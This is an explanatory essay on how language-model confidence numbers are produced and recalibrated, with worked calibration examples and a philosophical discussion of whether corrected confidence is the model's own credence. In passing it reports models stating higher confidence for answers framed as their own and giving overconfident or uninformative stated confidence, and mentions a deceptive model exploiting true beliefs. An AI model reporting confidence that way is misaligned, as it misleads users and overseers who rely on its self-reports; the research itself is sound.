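# Whether externally recalibrated confidence counts as a language model's own uncertainty

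## What kinds of confidence number does a language model give?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In research on such models, confidence means a number given as the probability that an answer is correct. People and programs use these numbers to decide which answers to accept and which to check. Several methods produce such numbers, and their results can differ widely for the same answer. Many rely on something that developers add to the model, so it is unclear whether the number measures any uncertainty of the model's own.

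Suppose a student uses an app to ask a model a four-option pharmacology question. The model answers B and writes that it is certain. It assigned the token B a probability of 0.95. The app shows the student 62%, because its developers had checked several thousand earlier answers and found that only 62% were right when the token probability was near 0.95.

It is not obvious which of these, if any, is the model's confidence. The model does output the word "certain", but that may be only a habit of phrasing. The 0.95 is a by-product of how the network picks its next token. The 0.62 is the best guide to whether B is right, but the network doesn't contain it, and the model would answer the next question in exactly the same way if the developers deleted their correction. Philosophers and engineers can reasonably have different requirements for calling an uncertainty the model's own, but both first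 need to know how each number is produced.

When the network reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's hidden state. From the final hidden state the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write it this way for a vocabulary of K tokens with logits z:

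probability of token k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the logit for B is 5, the logits for A, C and D are 1 each, and the rest of the vocabulary is negligible. Then the probability of B is 148.4 / (148.4 + 3 × 2.7), or about 0.95, and the other letters get a little under 0.02 each. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all four would not change these probabilities. The model then draws a token according to the probabilities (or takes the most likely one), appends it to the text and repeats the process.

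### Where the number can come from

Token probability is the nearest thing to a built-in confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls it the only signal that exists by construction. To score an answer of several tokens, one multiplies their probabilities, and often takes a root of the product so that long answers do not score lower just because they are long. The result applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim, which is what can be correct or incorrect. In an example from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability is split among these wordings. This problem mostly disappears in multiple-choice tests, where one letter is the whole answer, so much of the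 evidence on calibration comes from such tests. A related method, P(True), shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "true".

Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, as a percentage or in words. Users see this confidence, and it is often all they can get, because commercial services often withhold token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. The model generates the statement in the same way as the rest of its text. A position paper, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), concludes that training on text teaches a model how people talk about being sure, rather than how often people are right when they are sure. Stated numbers are also coarse. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning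 models mostly use a handful of values, and give the same ones to correct and incorrect answers.

A calibrator is a separate function that turns a raw score into a corrected confidence. Its makers collect answers they know to be right or wrong and choose the function that best fits the scores to the outcomes. The simplest calibrator, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number before the softmax. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. In the student's app, the model produces the raw score of 0.95, and the calibrator lowers it to 0.62 based on the record of the model's past mistakes.

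A probe estimates confidence from the model's hidden states rather than its output. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, record the hidden state at a fixed point, such as the last token of the answer, and train a small classifier to predict from it whether the answer is correct. Hidden states contain far more information than the single token the model outputs, so a probe may pick up information that neither the token probability nor the stated confidence reflects. Training the classifier also requires labelled answers.

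Sampling methods ask the model the same question many times and compare the responses. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses per question, reduced each to a short answer, usually with the help of another language model, and took the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses amount to Paris, 10 to Rome and 5 to Berlin, the confidence in Paris is 0.7. Semantic entropy uses the same groups of answers but measures the spread across all of them. It is the sum of each group's share times the natural logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. In this example it is 0.80, and it would be zero if every response agreed. Entropy can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that the usual calibration measures do not apply to it directly. Sampling needs no answer key, but a person or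 a program must decide which responses mean the same thing.

A conformal wrapper returns a set of answers instead of a single number. The user picks a rate, say 90%. After tuning on questions with known answers, the wrapper lists enough options for each new question that, on average, about 90% of its lists contain the correct answer. For the pharmacology question, it might list B and D. The 90% applies across many questions, so the chance that this particular list contains the correct answer may be higher or lower.

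### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence numbers can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. They discriminate well if they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, if a model gives 70% confidence to each of ten answers and seven are correct, its confidence is perfectly calibrated on those answers but does not discriminate between them at all.

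| Answer | Correct? | Raw confidence | After a calibrator | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | yes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | yes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | yes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 7 | yes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 9 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **ECE** | | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
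| **AUROC** | | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.205 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size / N) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

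In the raw column, all five answers at 0.9 are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. Only two of the five answers at 0.8 are correct, so the gap is 0.4. Each group is half of the total, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.25.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Seven correct and three incorrect answers make 21 pairs. In the raw column, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and the two answers tie in the other 6, so the AUROC is (15 + 3)/21, or 0.86.

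The calibrator replaces each confidence score with the fraction of answers at that score that were correct, so 0.9 becomes 1.0 and 0.8 becomes 0.4. (Five correct answers out of five are weak evidence for certainty, so a sensible calibrator would lower the 1.0 slightly.) The ECE drops to zero, but the AUROC does not change because the answers are still ranked in the same order.

The last column comes from a function that returns 0.7 whatever the question. Since seven answers in ten are correct, it is perfectly calibrated on this test. It also ties on all 21 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the same constant to show that calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions. A user who sees 0.7 beside an answer learns how often the model is right on such tests, but not whether this answer is more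 likely to be right than the others. On a harder test where accuracy was 50%, the function's confidence would be 20 percentage points too high.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. The constant scores 0.21, about the same as the badly calibrated raw numbers, while the corrected column scores 0.12.

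Something close to the constant function occurs in practice. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports results for GPT-5-mini on a set of texts rated for emotional dominance. Platt scaling cut the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.624 to 0.005, but the other published figures suggest that the scaled confidence barely varies between answers. Temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.351 and a Brier score of 0.251, about what one would get by assigning 0.5 to every answer when some 15% of the answers are right. At that accuracy, a constant confidence of 0.15 would give a Brier score of roughly 0.13, and the Platt-scaled confidence scored 0.130. Platt scaling therefore probably does little to tell good answers from bad ones, though it does accurately show that the model is usually wrong at this task.

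### Why developers correct the numbers

During pre-training, a model learns only to predict the next token of existing text, and the resulting "base" model tends to be fairly well calibrated. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve. Early reports, now dated, found that post-training harmed calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models looked very miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that calibration on the same multiple-choice questions was markedly worse after post-training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported similar damage to the token probabilities of Llama-70B. It also found that,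 for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated confidence combined with temperature scaling was generally better calibrated than the models' probabilities.

Instruction tuning also worsens calibration in newer open models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy rose by about 5 points on average, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities rose by 15.8 points. ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.137 in the larger Qwen3 model and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smaller Gemma model. Most of the rise came from the tuning itself, and a small part came from the chat format in which people normally use these models.

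Their results also show that it maklittle sense to speak of a model's confidence as a single number. For the tuned version of that larger Qwen3 model, the ECE was 0.137 by token probability, 0.194 by P(True) and 0.676 by stated percentage. The last figure is partly due to the design, since the researchers asked about all four options in turn, including the wrong ones. Another result is harder to explain away. When the researchers presented an identical answer as either the model's own or the user's, the stated percentage was on average 18 points higher for the model's "own" answer, even though who offers an answer doesn't affect whether it is correct.

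Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason for the difference between base and post-trained models. Suppose a base model gives its top answer 70% probability on a class of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would lower the model's prediction error on the training text, and long pre-training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument assumes that the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. Reinforcement learning for correct answers does not correct such a mismatch because, as Fan and colleagues observe, the reward does not depend on the model's confidence.

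In more than 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the frequencies of sampled answers were well calibrated for nearly all base models that answered directly. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and so were base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. Post-training does not always harm calibration, though, and its effect depends on the kind of training. Within one family of Mistral models, the version trained only to imitate example answers stayed better calibrated, while further training on preferences between answers made calibration much worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that additional training on example answers restored calibration in a small Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

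For the large commercial models, outsiders mostly have to rely on stated confidence, and its reliability varies by model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would earn an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105, so stated confidence can be informative. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing would. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a small company audit that included a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, with average stated confidences of 97.9% and 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same confidence as GPT-5.6-sol, 97.8%, but was right 84.3% of the time.

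The largest gaps between confidence and accuracy appear on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level questions. Its leaderboard in late 2026 lists calibration errors between 20 and 89 points. The test includes only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly, so a model whose confidence suits ordinary questions tends to be overconfident on it.

Model developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. People who build apps on these models have to use their own questions to measure and correct the gap between confidence and accuracy. That correction may not work on other questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature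 fitted on one dataset often fails on another.

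## What would make an uncertainty the model's own?

The developers of the student's app needed a number that matches how often the model is right, and their calibrator gave them one. They didn't have to ask whether the model has any degree of belief about the pharmacology question. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes eliciting a probability, as the developers did, from measuring a credence, a degree of belief that the model already has. Developers can elicit a good probability by adjusting any signal until the numbers fit the outcomes. A measurement can fail even when the numbers fit, because the model may have a different credence or none at all.

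Keeling and Street defend three claims about statements such as "the model is 70% confident that the answer is B". Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean such statements literally. The statements can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, because they are about drugs and capital cities, not about which token comes next. They also aren't shorthand for elicited probabilities, because many of the researchers say they want models to be honest about their internal states, which presupposes that models have such states.

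The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Probes of a model's hidden states can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. But they could do the same if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. And a state that marks sentences as true or false need not come in degrees, as a credence must.

The epistemic claim is that the usual methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them. Stated percentages vary from one run to the next, and the spread of sampled answers depends on settings such as temperature. Turning token probabilities into credences requires a rule that connects words to propositions, and the obvious rules fail. One such rule is to ask the model whether B is correct, add up the probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and other words for yes, and divide by the total for all the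 yes-words and no-words, because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". But the model may put 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably". "Probably" is also a good answer to the question, so the rule has to include it, and there is no obvious way to combine the two figures into one credence. Rewording the question also changes the figures.

These objections work against anyone who equates a credence with a single reading, but they are weaker against someone who treats many readings as noisy signs of something that can't be observed directly.

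### Credence as a cause and credence as a summary of choices

Decision theorists use "credence" in two senses. Mentalists take a credence to be a real psychological state that, together with the agent's desires, causes what the agent does. Behaviourists, whose view is common in economics, take it to be a number worked out from the agent's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules (for example, someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z), the agent can be described as maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. Behaviourists count those probabilities as the agent's credences, whatever happens inside the agent. Keeling and Street think that researchers who write about language models mean "credence" in the mentalist sense, since these researchers mostly cite stated percentages and repeated answers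 rather than choices, and hope to learn how the model works.

The app's 62% is not the model's credence on either reading, because it causes nothing in the model and the model's choices don't follow it. The readings disagree about a model that bets, hedges and asks for help exactly as someone with a credence of 0.8 would, but whose network reaches these decisions through unrelated processes. A behaviourist would say this model has a credence of 0.8, and a mentalist would not.

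A recent experiment comes close to a behaviourist test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 separate outputs, three of them judgements of probability and 13 of them decisions. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. An instruction to act if the probability is above 20%, a bet that wins four points or loses one, and a rule that a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm all call for the same choice. The researchers then asked whether one hidden number z between 0 and 1, a supposed degree of belief, could account for all 16 outputs. For each kind of decision they assumed that

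log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0

so that a higher belief always makes the action more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

In the most capable models, a z inferred from some outputs predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time (chance is 50%). Weaker models did much worse, and often required a higher z before acting when the action was described as a bet. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs together, which counts against a blanket distrust of stated confidence. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, likewise found only small gaps between stated beliefs and decisions in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder's result concerns beliefs about patients and players,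 however, and a model could have coherent credences about those without having any about whether its own answers are correct. It also leaves the mentalist's question open, since they did not look inside the models.

### Conditions for a belief-like state

Economists' standard way to get honest credences from people is to pay them by a rule such as the Brier score. Someone who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. With a true credence of 0.7, announcing 0.7 earns 79 cents on average, announcing 0.9 earns 75 and announcing 1 earns 70, so people earn the most on average by announcing their true credence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argued that this does not carry over to language models, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. They also thought models' behaviour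 was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. The newer experiment weakens that second point, at least for strong models.

Herrmann and Levinstein's other reason for looking inside the model still holds. Researchers can read every number in an open network, change any of them and watch what happens, which nobody can do with a human brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks how likely a sentence is to be true, and they set four conditions for calling it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

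Suppose researchers train a probe to read a number from the model's hidden states that they suspect is its confidence in answer B. To count as accurate, the number should be high for true statements and low for false ones on questions the model ought to know, such as textbook facts about common drugs. It should be near 0.5 for a claim nobody could know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. This requirement assumes that beliefs must be mostly right to explain why a model does well. But many other properties can correlate with truth on a given test, so an accurate probe may be tracking one of those instead. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but the probes' accuracy fell to 40–60% when the test included negated sentences.

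Coherence means that the probabilities fit together. If the probe gives 0.8 for "B is correct", it should give about 0.2 for "B is not correct", about 0.8 for a paraphrase, and no more than 0.8 for "B is correct and Paris is in France". An incoherent result can have more than one cause. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the frequencies of sampled answers contradict one another, either the credence is incoherent or the frequencies don't match it. Coherence isn't enough to make an uncertainty the model's own, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be largely coherent.

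Uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects, so that a probe fitted on pharmacology also reads the model's confidence about geography. This condition is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might store its uncertainty differently for each subject and still be uncertain in some sense, but researchers wouldn't know where to look for it when the subject changed.

The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. If researchers alter the hidden state so that the probe's number drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the model should start to hedge, look the drug up, or choose another option. If its behavior doesn't change, the number probably played no part in the answer. The test is difficult because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goals. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help a deceptive model as much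 as a truthful one, but the two would act differently.

An uncertainty can be the model's own and still be badly calibrated on harder questions, because it has to be accurate only where the model ought to know the answer. In the student's app, the model's own confidence could be the incorrect 0.95, and the correct 0.62 could belong to something else.

### Location, information, use and report

Disagreements about whose uncertainty a number expresses often come from different ideas of what ownership requires.

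Being in the weights, the numbers that training has fixed, does not seem enough to make an uncertainty the model's own. Keeling and Street presume that a model's credences, if it has any, are encoded there, and requiring this would exclude the app's calibrator. But the developers could build the calibrator into the network as an extra layer that sends 62% to the screen and nothing to the rest of the network. The 62% would then come from the weights, yet the model would still write that it is certain and would act no differently.

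We can also look for a model's own uncertainty outside its weights. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes lasting attitudes, which a network would store in its weights, from currently active ones, which would be in its hidden states and depend on the text so far. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. The same weights can therefore produce different uncertainties about the same question, so it may make more sense to ascribe an uncertainty to the model in one conversation than to the model in general.

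On another view, an uncertainty is the model's own if the model's states carry information about its likely errors. Suppose that rare drug names leave a trace in the hidden states, and that the model is often wrong about rare drugs. A probe could predict errors from the trace even if the trace had no effect on the model's output. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that a model may encode information that plays no role in its output. Similarly, a fever carries information about an infection, but the patient may not suspect one. *Are language models rational?* (2024) also holds that carrying information is not enough for belief.

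Under a use criterion, an uncertainty is the model's own if it guides what the model does. A model can meet this criterion without reporting its uncertainty honestly. For example, it might look up most of the drugs it would have got wrong, and few of the others, but write "certain" beside every answer. The uncertainty can also be poorly informed. If the state that triggers the lookups depends only on the length of the question, it guides the model but indicates little about whether the answer is right. The uncertainty can even come from outside the weights. If the app inserted "62%" into the model's prompt and the model then hedged, the model would be using an uncertainty that the calibrator had supplied.

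Finally, an uncertainty might count as the model's own if the model sincerely reports it. The difficulty is that the model may only be imitating people's reports. Keeling and Street illustrate this with a remark by Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. For example, a model might have learned from medical forums that people say "about 70%" when answering questions about drug interactions. If it happened to be right on 70% of such questions, its statements would be perfectly calibrated, even though it would have written 70% whichever option it had picked. Requiring sincerity excludes this case, but it assumes that the model already has an uncertainty to report. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models don't even make statements, because literal meaning requires certain intentions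 that models lack. Even if models do make statements, a report is evidence of an uncertainty and can't be what makes it the model's own.

The best criterion requires both information and use. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have converged on these two conditions, and Chalmers finds that appeals to both are increasingly common. Both are needed because the use condition excludes a trace of a rare drug name that the model doesn't use, while the information condition excludes a lookup triggered by a long question. Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. One wrong answer given at 0.9 confidence doesn't make the confidence mistaken, but a state that amounts to 0.9 confidence on answers that are right half the time misrepresents the model's chances of being right.

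### Could models have no credences at all?

Some philosophers would reject the question. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned against saying that a language model "knows" or "believes" things, arguing that a bare language model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time.

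A subtler doubt is whether the standards for beliefs apply to a model's internal states. *Are language models rational?* points out that a false belief is defective as a belief, whereas a model that predicts a common error in its training text has done what pre-training rewards. Millière and Buckner report the possible answer that later training rewards factual accuracy and so gives some internal states the function of tracking the world. This answer helps less with credences than with beliefs because, as Fan and colleagues observed, the usual reward for correct answers does not depend on the model's confidence, so it gives no state the function of tracking confidence.

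Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the key conditions of the main theories of representation. But they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

Wilder raises a problem for inferring credences from behaviour, since sufficiently odd beliefs and desires can explain any behaviour. If a model states 90% and then turns down a bet at even odds, it may not have a credence of 0.9, or it may have one and be averse to gambling. Choosing between these explanations requires a standard for what a rational agent with that credence would do. People don't fully meet such standards either, and nobody has established how closely an agent must meet them to count as having the credence.

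Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a term that can be used without settling any of this. A system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has the belief. By extension, a model has a quasi-credence of 0.7 in answer B if it hedges, bets and checks as an agent with that credence would. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that such states are too easy to have, since even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. The objection is weaker for quasi-credences, because having one requires graded responses across many decisions, which ELIZA did not produce.

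Nothing the model does depends on the app's 62%, so the number is not even a quasi-credence of the model. People who disagree about whether language models have minds can therefore still agree that this number isn't the model's own.

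## What does temperature scaling change, and what does it leave to the model?

The app's 62% still depends on the model. If the network had given the token B a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.95, the student would have seen a higher figure. The figure therefore comes from both the model and the calibrator. Temperature scaling is a good place to start when trying to separate their contributions, because its calibrator is a single number.

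### How the correction works

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T before the softmax:

probability of option k = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

The pharmacology question had logits of 5 for B and 1 for each of A, C and D. Dividing them by T = 2.5 gives 2 for B and 0.4 for each of the others, which lowers the probability of B, counting only these four options, from 0.95 to 0.62. A very large T would bring all four probabilities close to 0.25, and a T close to zero would bring B's close to 1. B remains the most probable option at any positive T, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest.

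The method became standard after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the large image classifiers of the time were overconfident. For one 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, a single temperature cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea back to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same kind of factor to test whether a set of probabilities varied too much or too little.

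Developers choose the T that gives the lowest average of −ln(probability of the correct option) on questions with known answers. This loss is about 0.05 when the correct option has a probability of 0.95, and nearly 4 when it has a probability of 0.02. Raising T reduces the loss on confident errors and increases it on confident successes, and the best T balances the two. If every question had the same logits as the pharmacology question and the model was right 62% of the time, the best T would be about 2.5. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss has a single lowest point as long as the model gets at least one question wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so a calibration set that is too small or too easy can make the model look certain of everything.

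Developers often have only one score per answer, such as a stated 95%. They can still correct a score c by adjusting its log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), which are 2.94 when c is 0.95. In the table, σ converts log-odds back into a probability.

| Map | Corrected confidence | What developers fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling of one score | σ(log-odds of c / T) | T |
| Platt scaling | σ(a × log-odds of c + b) | a and b |
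| Isotonic regression | a step function that never falls as c rises | the position and height of each step |

A temperature of 6 turns the single score of 0.95 into 0.62, and so does Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −1. A temperature of only 2.5 made the same correction when applied to all four logits, so "temperature scaling" refers to two different procedures.

The extra term b in Platt scaling can be essential, because dividing log-odds by T can bring a confidence of 0.95 down towards 0.5 but never below it. No temperature can therefore calibrate a model whose confidence is always above 50% and whose accuracy is below 50%, as Shen (2026) points out in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Shen asked eleven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for an answer and a percentage on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school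 science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions). The smallest model got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, so if it always stated more than 50%, temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.276. The best temperature brought its ECE to 0.283, while Platt scaling brought it to 0.060.

Even a logistic curve, which has two fitted parameters, can be too simple. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) fitted one to the entropy of the model's predictions and reported an ECE of 0.032 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but 0.073 for one with 1.7 billion. Combining three confidence scores reduced the larger model's ECE to 0.021.

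### Why the ordering stays the same

Suppose the app's developers pay a pharmacist to check the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence. If the calibrator is a strictly increasing function of one score, it can't send more of the wrong answers to the pharmacist, even if it improves calibration. It keeps the answers in the same order, so the pharmacist gets the same ones as before.

The same holds if the developers use a cut-off instead of a percentage. If the calibrator turns 0.95 into 0.62, then accepting every answer with a corrected confidence of at least 0.62 means accepting every answer with a raw confidence of at least 0.95. Every trade-off between accepting more answers and accepting fewer errors was already available with the raw scores. The AUROC can't change either, since it depends only on the ranking. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) relies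 on this when it fits a temperature to the final confidence of groups of models. Because the ranking stays fixed, any improvement in calibration comes from rescaling the scores.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, ran into this limit on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. They wanted a confidence cut-off above which at least 75% of answers would be correct. Their model, which they had trained by reinforcement learning to answer correctly, stated very high confidence whether it was right or wrong, and only 66.6% of the answers it gave with 100% confidence were correct. Temperature scaling compressed its confidence to between 38% and 62%, but the same answers were at the new maximum, so still only 66.6% of them were correct.

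Platt scaling preserves the ordering only if the slope a is positive. A negative slope would mean that the model's more confident answers had been right less often, and the calibrator would reverse the ranking. The slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and test that Shen fitted. A positive slope doesn't show that the ordering is good, however. On the test questions, the AUROC was slightly below 0.5 in five of the 22 cases, and the highest was 0.655. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science questions right and had an ECE of only 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost no help in finding the wrong answers.

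Isotonic regression is a partial exception because its steps are flat, so two answers with different raw scores can land on the same step and become tied. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and in the worst cases to one. If the pharmacist has time for only half of the answers on a step, the app has to choose which half arbitrarily. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) counts isotonic regression among the methods that leave the choice of answers unchanged, but this is true only if no tie falls across the cut-off.

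Correcting a single score also has a more general limit. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) divides a confidence score's average squared error into three parts: unpredictable randomness, information about the answer that the score leaves out, and error in the mapping from scores to probabilities. A calibrator that uses only the score can reduce only the mapping error. In the paper's example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, but 80% of the answers are right, and the wrong ones are all on questions where the model confuses minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 makes the calibration perfect and lowers the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. Someone who could see which questions involved minutes and hours could remove the remaining 0.16, but no function of the score can identify those questions, because the score is the same for every question.

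These results suggest that the model determines how answers rank by confidence, while the calibrator sets the scale. If the app shows lower confidence for the pharmacology answer than for an answer about aspirin, this is because the model gave the two answers different scores. The calibrator applies the same adjustment to every question and only sets the numbers shown. Similarly, an unmarked thermometer can show that today is warmer than yesterday. Huang and colleagues proposed judging uncertainty measures by their ordering alone, checking whether lower uncertainty goes with better answers on average, whatever the units. On this view, the app's 62% is the model's own uncertainty in units that the calibrator provides.

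### When the ordering changes

The proof that recalibration keeps questions in the same order of confidence applies only to functions of a single score. The original form of temperature scaling uses all the logits, so with three or more options it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence.

Suppose the model gives the three options of one question probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and those of another question 0.55, 0.45 and 0. (A softmax never gives exactly zero, but 0.0001 would work almost as well.) The model looks more confident about the first question. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The top probabilities are then 0.464 and 0.525, so the model now looks more confident about the second question.

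A formula from Rabanser and Papernot shows why. If r_j is the probability of option j divided by the probability of the top option, then

top probability at temperature T = 1 / (1 + sum of r_j^(1/T) over the other options)

In the question with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the ratio of each rival's probability to the top answer's is 0.33, and at T = 2 it grows to 0.58. In the other question, the only ratio that matters grows from 0.82 to just 0.90. A higher temperature raises the ratios of weak rivals proportionally more than those of strong ones, so it lowers the top answer's probability more when there are several weak rivals than when there is a single strong one. With two options, each question has only one ratio, so the order of the questions by confidence can't change.

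The two questions above swap places at a T of about 1.3 and stay reversed at every higher temperature. Rabanser and Papernot think such reversals are rare, because two questions swap places only at isolated temperatures and only if their logits fit together in a particular way. But those temperatures are only the points where the order changes, and a reversal can persist well beyond them. In a toy example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), three images rank A, B, C at T = 1, but B, A, C at T = 0.3 and A, C, B at T = 3.

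In Rabanser and Papernot's own tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but hardly changed how well the classifiers could set aside their errors, which suggests that the reordering matters little in practice. They also cite earlier studies in which it helped slightly. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a larger effect, with a temperature of about 15 lowering the AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789. Those networks were not language models, and a temperature of 15 is extreme, but the result shows that the one number the calibrator sets can make the ordering worse.

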